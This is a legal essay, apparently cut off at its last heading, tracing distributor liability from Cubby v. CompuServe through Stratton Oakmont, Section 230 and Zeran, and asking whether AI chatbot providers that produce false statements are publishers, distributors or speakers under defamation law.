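# Cubby v. CompuServe (1991) and distributor liability for AI providers

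## The 1991 case and the bookstore rule

*Cubby v. CompuServe Inc* (1991) concerned whether an online service that carries other people's writing is liable for libel in it as a newspaper would be, or only as a bookstore would be. CompuServe sold subscribers access to thousands of information sources, which they reached with a personal computer and a telephone line. A newsletter on the service had made unflattering remarks about a competitor, which sued both CompuServe and the newsletter's publisher. On October 29, 1991, Judge Peter Leisure of the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York ruled that CompuServe, like a bookstore, was not liable for statements that it neither knew of nor had reason to know of. Congress changed the law for online services five years later with the statute known as Section 230, but lawyers are using the older categories again to ask where the companies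 behind generative AI belong.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Defamation is the civil wrong of harming someone's reputation through a false statement of fact. Each American state has its own defamation law. The usual summary of what these laws share is the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, completed in 1977. Under the extracts in Yale Law Tech (2021), a plaintiff must show a false and defamatory statement about the plaintiff, an unprivileged publication of it to a third party, and fault amounting at least to negligence. The plaintiff must also show that the publication caused "special harm", unless the law treats that kind of statement as actionable without it. A statement is defamatory if it tends to lower a person in the eyes of the community or to deter others from dealing with that person.

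In defamation law, "publication" means communication to at least one person other than the victim, so a private letter can be a publication. *Project Spotlight* (Lidsky, Post and Morinigo, 2026), an interview with the two law professors drafting the next Restatement on the subject, gives the example of someone who telephones a man and calls him a criminal. The man may be very upset, but nobody else thinks less of him, and he has no defamation claim.

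How much fault the plaintiff must show depends largely on who the plaintiff is. A private person suing over a matter of public concern must prove at least negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care over whether the statement is true. Public officials must prove "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The Supreme Court drew this requirement from the First Amendment in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later extended it to public figures. Justice Morgan (1985), in *Janklow v. Viking Press*, a South Dakota case about a book, drew on earlier rulings that ill will alone does not prove actual malice and that the plaintiff must show the defendant was well aware the statement was probably false.

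A plaintiff can sue the speaker, meaning the person or body whose own statement is at issue, or a publisher. A publisher here is someone who issues or repeats a statement with control over its content, as a newspaper does with a reader's letter. Under section 578 of the Restatement, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is liable as if he had made it first, so accurate quotation is no defense by itself.

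A distributor, such as a bookstore, library or newsstand, passes on other people's publications without editing them. Section 581 makes an exception for distributors, under which they are liable for passing along a third person's libel only if they knew, or had "reason to know", that the material was defamatory. This is the knowledge standard. As section 12 defines it, "reason to know" depends on what a reasonable person would infer from information the distributor already has, and it does not require the distributor to look for more. Under the official comment, which Morgan quoted, a news dealer has "no duty to examine the various publications that he offers for sale", unless special circumstances should warn the dealer about a particular one.

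The knowledge standard is easily confused with actual malice because both concern what the defendant knew. The knowledge standard is about knowing that a defamatory statement is there, while actual malice is about knowing that it is false. A librarian may know that a biography accuses a senator of taking bribes without knowing whether the senator took them.

The distributor rule was old by 1991. Helper (1939), in *Libel and Slander*, reported a Michigan decision of that year about a newspaper's false account of testimony at a criminal trial. The court held that the privilege for reports of judicial proceedings did not protect the newspaper, even if its mistake was innocent. The paper's local distributor was not liable, because it did not know about the libel or about anything that should have alerted it.

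### The bookseller and the obscene novel

The rule's constitutional support comes from an obscenity case, *Smith v. California*. A Los Angeles ordinance banned keeping an obscene book in any place that sold books, and the state courts read it to apply even to booksellers who didn't know what was in the book. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case, Eleazer Smith, a 72-year-old bookseller, was sentenced to 30 days in jail over *Sweeter Than Life*, a pulp novel he had never read. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction.

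In *Smith v. California* (1959), Justice Brennan accepted that the state could punish the sale of obscene books, but he objected to the effect on lawful ones. A seller who faces jail for any obscene book on the shelves, even one he has not read, will tend to stock only books he has inspected. He cannot inspect very many, so lawful books disappear along with the obscene ones. "The bookseller's burden would become the public's burden", Brennan wrote, and the state would indirectly impose a restriction that it could not constitutionally impose directly.

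California's side had compared the ordinance to food and drug laws, under which a seller's ignorance is no excuse. Brennan answered that nothing in the Constitution specifically prevents a state from making food distributors the strictest censors of their own merchandise, but the guarantees of free speech and a free press prevent it from doing the same to booksellers. He also rejected the worry that booksellers would lie about what they knew, because a court can infer knowledge from the circumstances, without a witness who saw the seller reading the book. Justice Hugo Black, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, objected that if knowledge is so easy to prove, legislatures can continue censorship by adding a few words to their laws.

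In *Smith*, the Court struck down liability that required no mental element. It expressly declined to say what mental element would be enough, or whether a state might in some circumstances require a bookseller to investigate further. So the case rules out strict liability for booksellers, but it does not establish the "knew or had reason to know" formula, which came from the common law of libel.

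### CompuServe, Rumorville and Skuttlebut

CompuServe's subscribers paid a membership fee and a charge for time online. The service included more than 150 "forums", each made up of bulletin boards, live conferences and databases on one topic. CompuServe had contracted with an independent company, Cameron Communications, to "manage, review, create, delete, edit and otherwise control the contents" of one of these, the Journalism Forum, according to editorial and technical standards that CompuServe set.

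Cameron Communications had a second contract, with Don Fitzpatrick Associates of San Francisco. Fitzpatrick's firm published Rumorville USA, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism, supplied it to the forum, and accepted total responsibility for its contents. CompuServe had no contract with Fitzpatrick's firm and paid it nothing. Readers of Rumorville had to make their own arrangements with the firm, and CompuServe took no share of what the firm charged them. CompuServe earned only the standard fees that every subscriber paid.

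The firm loaded each issue directly into CompuServe's computers, where approved subscribers could read it immediately, so CompuServe had no opportunity to review it first. CompuServe also maintained that it had received no notice of any complaint about Rumorville or its producers before the lawsuit.

In 1990 Robert Blanchard and a company, Cubby, Inc., developed Skuttlebut, a database of news and gossip about television news and radio, planned as a rival to Rumorville. According to the two plaintiffs, Rumorville carried false statements about them on separate occasions that April. One suggested that people at Skuttlebut had obtained Rumorville's information "through some back door". Another said that Blanchard's previous employer, the broadcaster WABC, had "bounced" him, and a third described Skuttlebut as a "new start-up scam".

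Blanchard and Cubby sued CompuServe and Fitzpatrick under New York law for libel, business disparagement and unfair competition. CompuServe asked for summary judgment, which a judge grants without a trial when the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters and the law favors the party asking. For that request only, CompuServe did not contest that the remarks were defamatory. It argued that it was a distributor of the remarks rather than their publisher.

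### How the judge got to the bookstore

Leisure started from the rule that anyone who repeats a libel is as liable as its author. Without exceptions, that rule would have made CompuServe liable. But New York courts had long exempted vendors and distributors who neither knew nor had reason to know of the defamation, and Leisure, relying on *Smith*, traced that exemption to the First Amendment. *Smith* was a criminal case, so he used *Sullivan* to extend its reasoning to civil libel. In *Sullivan*, the Supreme Court had observed that fear of a damages award may inhibit speech more than fear of prosecution.

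Leisure then compared CompuServe's service to a library, calling it "in essence an electronic, for-profit library", on two main grounds. First, CompuServe could refuse a publication altogether, but once it had agreed to carry one it had little or no control over the contents, particularly where an unrelated company ran the forum. Second, reading everything it carried in search of libels was no more feasible for CompuServe than for any other distributor. For the second point, Leisure relied on a federal appeals court, which had said that a national distributor of hundreds of periodicals has no duty to monitor each issue, and on a New York City court that in 1987 had given a computerized news service the same protection as older means of delivering news.

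Judge Leisure concluded that holding an electronic news vendor to a harsher rule than a newsstand would unduly burden the free flow of information. He held that CompuServe's liability depended on whether it "knew or had reason to know of the allegedly defamatory Rumorville statements".

The practicality ground is stronger than the control ground. CompuServe had somewhat more control than the library comparison implies, because it set editorial standards for the forum, which libraries do not do for the authors they stock, and kept a contractual right to remove text that broke them. Leisure discussed those contract terms only later in the opinion, under a different heading, and did not ask whether they made CompuServe more like a publisher. The plaintiffs do not seem to have offered any evidence that CompuServe had ever used those terms on Rumorville.

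CompuServe pointed to the number of publications it carried and the speed at which Rumorville went online. The plaintiffs then had to offer specific facts suggesting that CompuServe knew about the statements, and they had almost none. They said someone had told CompuServe that people connected with Skuttlebut might be "hacking" into Rumorville. Leisure called this "wholly irrelevant" because a distributor has to know, or have reason to know, about the statement itself, and a warning about possible hackers did not tell CompuServe that a newsletter had accused them of hacking.

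The plaintiffs' poor lawyering may have helped CompuServe. In the formal statement that the court's local rules required, they never disputed that CompuServe had no chance to review Rumorville before it appeared, so the court treated this central fact as admitted. They also complained that they had taken no depositions, but Judge Leisure refused to delay his ruling because they raised this in a brief instead of a sworn affidavit and did not explain what they hoped to learn or how it would affect the case.

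### The other claims

The business disparagement claim had an uncertain legal basis, since New York courts rarely used the term and had never set out its elements. Leisure concluded that the two nearest equivalents, actions for defaming a business and for trade libel, would both require proof that CompuServe knew or had reason to know of the statements. The plaintiffs also alleged that unspecified defendants had telephoned other database services to call them hackers. The alleged calls were unrelated to what Rumorville printed, and the plaintiffs had not contested CompuServe's denial that its people were involved. The claim of unfair competition through disparagement failed for the same lack of knowledge, because it requires an intentional falsehood.

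The plaintiffs also argued that Cameron Communications and Fitzpatrick's firm were CompuServe's agents, which could have made CompuServe liable for their wrongs regardless of what it knew. An agent works under the principal's direction and control, while an independent contractor answers only for the result. Leisure held that Cameron Communications was an independent contractor. CompuServe could remove text that broke its standards, but he considered this control over the result of the work. CompuServe had also promised to train Cameron Communications and to indemnify it against claims over material in the forum, and Leisure held that neither promise gave CompuServe enough control. Fitzpatrick's firm was even further removed from CompuServe, at most "an independent contractor of an independent contractor".

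### Early reactions and unsettled points

In *The CompuServe Case*, Mike Godwin (1992), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group for computer users, welcomed the decision as a correct analysis of what online services need from the First Amendment. Godwin explained that readers expect a publisher, but not a bookstore, to review everything before it goes out. Godwin left the rival service Prodigy out of the comparison because its users could not post freely. Prodigy later lost the next important case, *Stratton Oakmont*, in 1995. Godwin also argued that if an obscenity ruling protects an online service from libel suits, it should protect the same service in obscenity cases.

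A longer account by Godwin (1993), in *Internet Libel*, was more careful about the decision's reach but misstated the test as "actual knowledge", when Leisure had also included reason to know. The difference matters to a service that has ignored warnings. Godwin also asked whether the result depended on the contracts, and thought it would probably be the same if an ordinary subscriber had posted the libel, since nothing in *Smith* depends on a subcontract. That seems right as far as the legal test goes, although Leisure did say that CompuServe's lack of control was especially clear where an unrelated company managed the forum.

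The ruling had limited value as precedent because it came from a single trial judge, no appeals court reviewed it, and, as Godwin pointed out, it did not bind courts in other jurisdictions. Leisure did not have to decide whether the remarks were defamatory, because CompuServe had conceded for purposes of the motion that they were.

The judge also did not have to say what a service must do after a complaint, because the record showed none. The Restatement's wording suggests that distributors lose their protection once they know the material is defamatory. Lidsky and colleagues describe the 1977 rule as a "notice and takedown" regime: a library that hears that one of its books is defamatory has to pull the book or be ready to defend a lawsuit, which it might still win. In the South Dakota case, Governor William Janklow had notified several bookstores that *In the Spirit of Crazy Horse* libeled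 him, and they went on selling it. Morgan wrote that it would be "ridiculous" for the author to escape liability because nobody could prove malice while a bookseller or a public library was liable simply for knowing that the book contained something defamatory. A public official therefore had to prove actual malice against the booksellers as well, and a letter of complaint does not by itself prove it.

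Godwin noticed the gap in 1993 and guessed that courts might fill it by giving online services the same routine protection that bookstores had. He observed that few plaintiffs thought of suing a bookstore, even over books whose libel cases were widely reported. The common-law rule is now changing. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* has a new section on publication by distributors, which the institute's members approved at their 2026 annual meeting, subject to amendments. Its drafters say they changed the 1977 rule to allow for new modes of communication.

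## What became of the distributor rule after 1991

### Prodigy and the Money Talk posts

On October 23 and 25, 1994, an unidentified user of the online service Prodigy posted messages on Money Talk, its bulletin board about stocks and investments. The user accused Stratton Oakmont, a securities firm, and its president, Daniel Porush, of criminal fraud in a stock offering, and called the firm a "cult of brokers who either lie for a living or get fired". Stratton Oakmont and Porush sued for libel and asked for an early ruling that Prodigy was a publisher of the posts. With that ruling, they would not have to prove that Prodigy knew about the posts.

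Justice Stuart Ain, a trial judge in Nassau County, New York, decided *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* in 1995. Prodigy had marketed itself since 1990 as a family service and compared itself in print to a responsible newspaper. Its guidelines warned users that it would remove notes in bad taste after a complaint. Software screened every post for offensive language. Prodigy also contracted with "Board Leaders", who enforced the guidelines and could delete a note and send its author a prewritten explanation.

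Prodigy replied that it had stopped reviewing every message by hand long before October 1994, and that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day. Ain noted that Prodigy had produced no documents showing the change of policy. He did not really answer the point about volume, although Leisure had treated the same difficulty as a main reason for protecting CompuServe.

Ain distinguished *Cubby* because Prodigy had both told the public that it controlled what appeared on its boards and exercised that control through software, guidelines and Board Leaders. He reasoned that deleting a note for bad taste is a decision about content, and that a service making such decisions acts like a newspaper even if its control is incomplete. He said he agreed with *Cubby* and that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookstores and libraries, but that Prodigy had lost that position by its "conscious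 choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control".

Control over content made a service a publisher only if the service used it. Ain discussed an earlier case in which apple growers sued local television stations for broadcasting a CBS report. The stations had the contractual right and the technical means to censor the program, and those on the west coast had three hours to do so, but they aired it unchanged and the court dismissed the claims. Prodigy's Board Leaders, by contrast, removed notes. Ain did not find that anyone at Prodigy had read the posts about Stratton Oakmont, so Prodigy became their publisher because it had removed other people's messages.

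He also held that the Board Leader for Money Talk, Charles Epstein, was Prodigy's agent in monitoring the board, despite a contract that said he was not. Leisure had held that the company that ran CompuServe's Journalism Forum was not CompuServe's agent, though it too edited to its client's standards.

The ruling did not establish that the posts were libelous, as reader Brendon McNamara pointed out in Computer underground Digest (1995), an electronic newsletter that reprinted the opinion a week later. The parties then settled. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP), Prodigy said it was sorry if the posts had injured the plaintiffs' reputation, but its lawyers denied that this was an apology. Stratton Oakmont agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to have the ruling overturned.

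Together the two decisions gave online services a reason not to moderate. A service that removed obscene or insulting posts risked liability as a publisher for every libel it missed, while one that removed nothing could expect the knowledge standard to apply. Ain foresaw this objection and replied that customers who wanted a family service would pay enough to cover the added legal risk. He offered no evidence for this, and he acknowledged that Congress might soon make the issue moot.

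### What Congress wrote

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996. Its main provision, subsection (c)(1), bars courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". An interactive computer service is, roughly, any system that gives multiple users access to a server. An information content provider is anyone who bears responsibility, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information that people reach through such a service. Subsection (c)(2) protects good-faith efforts to restrict objectionable material, and another subsection overrides inconsistent state law.

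In *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc., & another* (2026), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts reviewed the legislative history of Section 230. Representative Christopher Cox told the House that the measure would protect "computer Good Samaritans" who screened out offensive material, and would keep the federal government from regulating content on the internet. A 1996 Senate report listed overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as one of the section's specific purposes.

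The words "in whole or in part" mean that a statement can have more than one information content provider, so a service that helps create unlawful content loses its protection for that content. Courts generally ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. A federal appeals court denied protection to Roommates.com, a site for finding roommates, because it wrote questions and suggested answers that drew out allegedly discriminatory preferences. The review site Yelp kept its protection in a later case because it had not contributed to what made a user's words defamatory.

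Under Section 230, Prodigy's moderation would no longer have made it the publisher of what its users wrote. The statute was less clear about a service that, like a bookstore, had received a complaint about something it distributed, because subsection (c)(1) mentions publishers and speakers but not distributors.

### Zeran and the flood of complaints

Kenneth Zeran ran a business from his home in Seattle. On April 25, 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, somebody posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack, with instructions to call "Ken" at Zeran's number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with it, called AOL that day. An employee promised to remove the post but said AOL did not publish retractions. More advertisements appeared over the following days, while Zeran kept calling AOL. By April 30 he was receiving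 an abusive call about every two minutes. The next day, an Oklahoma City radio announcer read the first post on air and urged listeners to call him.

Zeran sued AOL for removing the messages too slowly, refusing a retraction and failing to screen out later messages. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Cubby*, he had evidence of notice. His lawyers argued that because Congress had used only the word "publisher", AOL could still be liable as a distributor once it knew about a statement.

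In *Zeran v. America Online*, Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) rejected this argument for the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. He called distributor liability "merely a subset, or a species, of publisher liability". Nobody can be liable for defamation without publishing something, he reasoned, so a bookseller who is liable must also be a kind of publisher. He read *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont* as applying different standards of fault within publisher liability. Notice did not take AOL out of that category, because a service that receives a complaint has to decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the message, and those are a publisher's decisions.

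Wilkinson then considered what liability after notice would do to a service with millions of users. Each complaint would require a quick investigation, a legal judgment about whether the message was defamatory, and a decision whether to risk leaving it up. Because a service could be sued for keeping a message but not for removing one, it would tend to remove whatever people complained about, true or false. Anyone who disliked a message could create the basis for a lawsuit just by complaining. A service that screened its own boards would also discover more potential libels and so increase its exposure, which was the problem Congress had set out to fix.

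The opinion's argument from incentives is stronger than its argument from the word "publisher." Wilkinson showed that the word can include a bookstore, but it also has a narrower meaning, and he had to rely on the statute's purposes to show that Congress meant the broader one.

*Zeran* quickly became the standard reading. In *The law that built the internet and continues to test the courts*, internet law scholar Eric Goldman told the Daily Journal that the decision "cleared the field" by arriving before many contrary precedents existed. The Florida courts followed *Zeran* in *Doe v. AOL*, even though the plaintiff had framed the claim as distributor liability under section 581 of the Restatement.

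### The case against Zeran

Critics attacked the decision early. *Zeran v. AOL*, an article published by FindLaw, objected that Wilkinson had found a broad purpose of promoting free speech in a part of the Communications Decency Act that Congress wrote to encourage screening and blocking. The best-known criticism came from Justice Clarence Thomas (2020) in *Malwarebytes, Inc. v. Enigma Software Grp. USA, LLC*, a dispute between two makers of filtering software. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, Thomas attached a statement, which has no force as precedent, urging the Court to examine Section 230 in a suitable case.

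Thomas thought that courts had read distributor immunity into a statute that does not contain it. Congress wrote in subsection (c)(2) that no provider "shall be held liable" for removing certain material, and it could have used the same words in subsection (c)(1) if it had wanted to end all liability for other people's content. Instead, it wrote only that a service may not be treated as the publisher or speaker of that content. Thomas also pointed out that *Stratton Oakmont*, decided a year before the statute, used "publisher" and "distributor" as separate terms. He found it odd that Congress would implicitly abolish distributor liability in the same act that made it a crime to knowingly display obscene material to children, even if someone else had created it.

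The comparison with subsection (c)(2) is hard to rebut. The argument from the obscenity offense is weaker, since Congress could easily have wanted to punish people who knowingly show obscenity to children while sparing online services from libel suits. The evidence on vocabulary is divided. Ain wrote that Prodigy was "a publisher rather than a distributor", as Thomas's argument requires. But Thomas conceded that a leading treatise on torts calls distributors "secondary publishers", and Leisure treated the bookstore rule in *Cubby* as an exception to the rule that anyone who repeats a libel is liable, which fits Wilkinson's account.

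The Texas Supreme Court answered Thomas in 2021 by repeating Wilkinson's point that distributor liability is in some ways a subset of publisher liability. Goldman, in *Justice Thomas Writes a Misguided Anti-Section 230 Statement*, called the statement wrong in substance and complained that Thomas had written it without hearing the parties argue the issue. Eugene Volokh, another law professor, preferred the broad reading as policy and considered it defensible as law, but still called Thomas's analysis "forceful and thoughtful" in a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Justice Thomas Writes in Favor of a Narrow Reading*.

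Lawyers were still disputing in 2026 whether Congress had preserved the difference between publishers and distributors. Senator Josh Hawley (2026), in *Doe v. Twitter*, urged the Supreme Court to hold that it had. X Corp. (2026) replied in its own brief that courts had unanimously rejected the petitioners' readings of the statute. The Cato Institute (2026), in *Babylon Bee v. Bonta*, a challenge to a California law on online platforms, accused the state of misreading history when it relied on a similar distinction. But according to Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026), Judge Ryan Nelson of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, argued in a concurring opinion in *Doe v. Meta* that courts should restore the distinction between publishers and distributors.

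### The Massachusetts ruling on Meta

The Massachusetts decision of April 10, 2026, can be read as a victory for Thomas's side. The state had sued Meta over Instagram features, such as infinite scroll and autoplay, that it said were designed to make children use the service compulsively. Meta argued that Section 230 bars any claim about a publisher's activities, including its choices about how and when to show users' posts. David Kravitz, the state's solicitor, distinguished between "engaging in publication activity and being treated as a publisher", according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta's Litigation Shield Under Fire in Massachusetts Court*.

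The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts sided with the state and gave "publisher" its common-law meaning. Under that meaning, a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it would make the company liable for communicating information to someone other than the information's subject, and if that liability depends on what the information says. Liability for Instagram's features did not depend on what the posts said, because the features allegedly kept children scrolling regardless of content. The deception claims concerned Meta's own statements about safety.

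No one in the case had brought a distributor claim, and the court did not revive distributor liability. A libel claim against a bookstore meets both of the court's conditions, because the store passed the book to readers and the harm comes from its words. In a footnote, the court repeated Wilkinson's warning that liability after notice would chill speech much as publisher liability would. So a plaintiff in Zeran's position would probably still lose in Massachusetts. Goldman, in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, wrote that the court had severely limited Section 230 in the state or perhaps eliminated it. His claim seems too strong for libel in users' posts.

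The court did give online services one procedural benefit by holding that Section 230 protects them from being sued at all, which lets them appeal immediately if a trial judge refuses to dismiss a case. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that the statute is only a defense to liability. Mike Masnick objected in *Section 230 stories* (Masnick and Beadon, 2026) that the statute is valuable mainly because it ends bad cases before they become expensive.

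### Liability after notice in England

England also passed a statute in 1996, the Defamation Act, but it kept a form of the knowledge standard. Section 1 protected someone who was not the author, editor or publisher of a statement, had taken reasonable care, and neither knew nor had reason to believe that they were contributing to a defamatory publication. In *Godfrey v Demon Internet Limited* (1999), the court considered whether this defence protected an internet provider that had ignored a complaint.

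A third party had posted a message defaming Dr. Laurence Godfrey in soc.culture.thai, a discussion group that Demon carried on its server. Godfrey complained, but Demon left the message up until its system automatically deleted it some days later. SCL's *Internet Defamation* (2006) notes that he limited his claim to the period after Demon knew about the message. Mr Justice Morland held that Demon published the message each time a customer opened it, and he struck out the section 1 defense because Demon had known of the defamatory content. According to HoldtheFrontPage, Godfrey later settled this claim and a second one against Demon for an apology, £15,000 and his costs.

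*Godfrey v Demon* supports Wilkinson's view that the word "publisher" can include distributors, because Demon counted as a publisher at common law even though it was not one in the Act's special sense. It also supports Zeran's side, because the English court could still make liability depend on knowledge, as his lawyers had wanted. English law was harsher on the defendant, however, because, as Morland explained, an English distributor had to prove its innocence, while in America the plaintiff has to disprove it.

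The law firm CMS, in *Website dangers*, warned afterwards that site owners took a considerable risk if they did not remove messages as soon as they received a complaint, and asked whether they would have the time or desire to investigate. This is the incentive Wilkinson had predicted, but one firm's advice does not show how many lawful messages site owners removed.

### If Section 230 does not apply

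Section 230 displaces the common law only for information that somebody else provided. If a statement falls outside it, as some lawyers argue that AI output does, state defamation law applies, including the rules that Leisure applied in *Cubby*. As Thomas said of narrowing the statute, plaintiffs could bring their claims but would still have to prove them. The company could ask for the knowledge standard if it had passed on another person's publication without editing it. If the company moderated content, the plaintiff could cite *Stratton Oakmont*, though that ruling binds other courts no more than *Cubby* does.

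Under *Cubby*, AOL's liability to Zeran would have depended heavily on the details of his complaints. AOL would not have been liable for the first advertisement before he telephoned, unless it already had reason to know of it. After the call it knew about that advertisement, and a jury might have had to decide whether it acted quickly enough. Liability for the later advertisements would have been harder to decide. AOL could not have known about them before they appeared, but repeated calls about the same hoax and the same telephone number might have given it reason to know that more were coming.

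## Whether an AI provider is a publisher, a distributor or a speaker

In *"Liar in a Crowded Theater" with Jeff Kosseff*, a podcast interview published in early 2024 by the free-speech group FIRE, Kosseff describes advising media companies before he taught law. He received many complaints about user comments on television stations' websites. He would reply with a one-page letter citing Section 230, and the complaint would go away. An AI provider could send the same letter about a chatbot's answers only if those answers count as information that somebody else provided.

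Kosseff, who wrote a history of the statute, *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet* (2019), does not seem to have compared CompuServe with an AI company. He said in the interview that Mark Zuckerberg could not have built Facebook the way he did if he had faced potential liability for everything people posted. He also discussed lawsuits over the design of apps, such as a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed, but not who should be liable for a chatbot's false statements. His 2026 book with Jacob Mchangama covers AI as a tool of surveillance and censorship and as a new target for content restrictions, according to The Future of Free Speech, the organization Mchangama directs.

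The bookstore comparison comes from Eugene Volokh's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a 2023 draft on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. He reasoned that a bookstore can be liable once it learns that a particular book contains a libel, even though nobody at the store wrote it. AI companies should therefore be "at least as liable as bookstores and newsstands", even though nobody at the company writes or edits a false answer. Volokh relied on section 581 of the Restatement and on *Janklow*, the South Dakota case about a governor and several booksellers, rather than on *Cubby*. *Cubby* is useful for testing the comparison because Judge Leisure explained which facts made CompuServe resemble a bookstore.

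### CompuServe's facts and a chatbot's

In Cubby, another firm wrote Rumorville, and CompuServe had little control over the contents, had no chance to review an issue before it went online, and had received no complaint. These facts fit a company that hosts someone else's model fairly well, but fit a chatbot that invents an accusation poorly.

| Fact in *Cubby* | Chatbot that invents a claim | Chatbot that summarizes web pages | Host of another company's model |
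|---|---|---|---|
| Outside author | No | Only for what the pages contain | Partly: an outsider built the model |
| No review before release | True of staff, not of software | True of staff, but software can check the summary against the pages | True of staff, not of software |
| No editorial control | No | No | Yes, if the host leaves the model unchanged |
| No notice | Yes, until a complaint | Yes, until a complaint | Yes, until a complaint |

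A language model generates text by predicting the next words, usually without copying from any one document. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) reports that an older version of ChatGPT falsely described Lemley, a law professor, as liable for misappropriating trade secrets. The paper suggests that the model associated his name with trade secrets because he had written articles about them. If so, the false statement had no outside author comparable to Rumorville's publisher.

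Henderson and colleagues imagined a user who supplies the accusation by asking for a story about a robbery by someone named Brian Lee. The user knows the story is fiction, so it does not defame any real Brian Lee, and if the user passes it on as fact, liability should fall on the user. A user who asks what crimes Brian Lee has committed is asking for facts, so a false answer is a false factual claim.

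When a chatbot summarizes web pages accurately, the content comes from outside authors, but the chatbot is still not much like a bookstore because it rewrites what it passes on. If it confuses two companies or adds a crime that none of the pages mention, nobody else wrote the false part. Techdirt's *liability* page reported that a Munich court took this view of Google's search summaries in 2026. Exact quotation is safer for the provider, but it can also mislead. Henderson and colleagues described a system that, when asked what to do during a seizure, quoted from a medical site's list of things not to do.

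In 2023, Hugging Face's chat service hosted only other developers' models. Henderson and colleagues wrote in a footnote that such a host probably has Section 230 protection, although the model's creator may not. The common-law comparison with CompuServe is less exact, because Fitzpatrick's firm gave CompuServe a finished newsletter, while a developer gives the host a system that generates text later, when one of the host's customers asks for it. Lemley's general rule in Nover's *Section 230 won't be a savior for Generative AI* is also less favorable to hosts, since it places liability on whoever deploys the model.

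No employee reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, and a provider could not hire enough people to read them all, just as CompuServe could not read its whole library. But a provider can run software that checks an answer before it appears, which CompuServe could not do with Rumorville. In 2023 such checks were unreliable and sometimes expensive. Henderson and colleagues found the research on automated fact-checking inconsistent, and noted that a system that keeps revising its answer makes the user wait and costs more to run.

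The provider also has much more control than CompuServe had. It chooses the training data, pays people to write sample answers and rate the model's attempts, and decides which requests the model should refuse. Justice Ain held Prodigy to be a publisher based on less control than this. However, the provider controls how the model tends to answer, without choosing each sentence as a newspaper editor can. Nobody at OpenAI chose the sentence about Lemley, for example. A host that runs someone else's model unchanged lacks even this general control, but it gains some if it trains the model further or adds its own instructions.

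Whether a provider had notice depends on what people have reported to it. Every provider knows that its models make false statements, and many warn users about it. Under *Cubby* that general knowledge would probably not be enough, because Leisure's test concerned knowledge of the particular statement. Henderson and colleagues expected courts to make a similar distinction in defamation cases against AI companies, but they considered the point unsettled.

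### Whose information it is under Section 230

Former Representative Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, does not think it covers chatbots. He told The Washington Post in 2023 that a service loses its immunity if it contributed to creating or developing the content, and that ChatGPT creates content, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*. The statute supports him because its definition of an information content provider includes anyone responsible even "in part" for creating content, and the company that built and runs a model seems to have at least some part in the new text it generates. At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond selecting or analyzing other people's content.

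Volokh also made a practical argument, quoted in Reason, that immunity would leave the libeled person with no recourse "against anyone". Under Section 230, Kenneth Zeran could still, in principle, sue whoever posted the T-shirt advertisements. When a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, there is often no such poster to sue.

The main objection to treating the company as the speaker is that it did not choose the words and often could not have predicted them, and the user's prompt may have influenced them more. Goldman, also quoted by Reason, has suggested that the law might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators", a status without clear precedent. The company's inability to predict the words seems a better argument against fault than against authorship, since a company can help create a sentence it did not foresee. Henderson and colleagues expected courts to treat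 a company's decision to deploy a chatbot as its own act, although some copyright rulings attribute an automatic response to the user who requested it.

Cox's reading of Section 230 does not bind courts, because he is a former legislator. If a company loses Section 230's protection, it loses a defense, but the plaintiff must still prove the underlying claim.

Jess Miers argued the opposite in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), a response to Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar who considered ChatGPT a co-creator of its output. The argument for protection is that the output derives from what other people wrote. Its best support comes from rulings on search engines. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a federal appeals court protected the snippets Google automatically generates under its search results, because their content came entirely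 from the pages they described. A chatbot that closely follows its sources does something similar.

This argument is much weaker when the sources do not contain the accusation. An article in the Daily Journal made this objection to the idea that chatbots merely "remix" their training data. It cited Volokh's observation that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has already encountered; people are still liable when the result is libelous.

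Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, has since moved closer to Cox's view. Miers told Reason that chatbots are "tightly controlled, expressive systems" that reflect their developers' intentions, so providers at least partly create the output and fall outside Section 230. Miers wants a new immunity for generative AI, and finds it hard to justify holding a company liable when it took reasonable precautions and a user deliberately got around them.

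Miers still opposes a blanket exclusion, and warned on a panel that one could affect long-standing online practices well beyond chatbots, according to a summary in The Future of Free Speech's *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics*. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed such an exclusion in 2023, but Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked it, according to Fortune (2025).

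### Fault before and after a complaint

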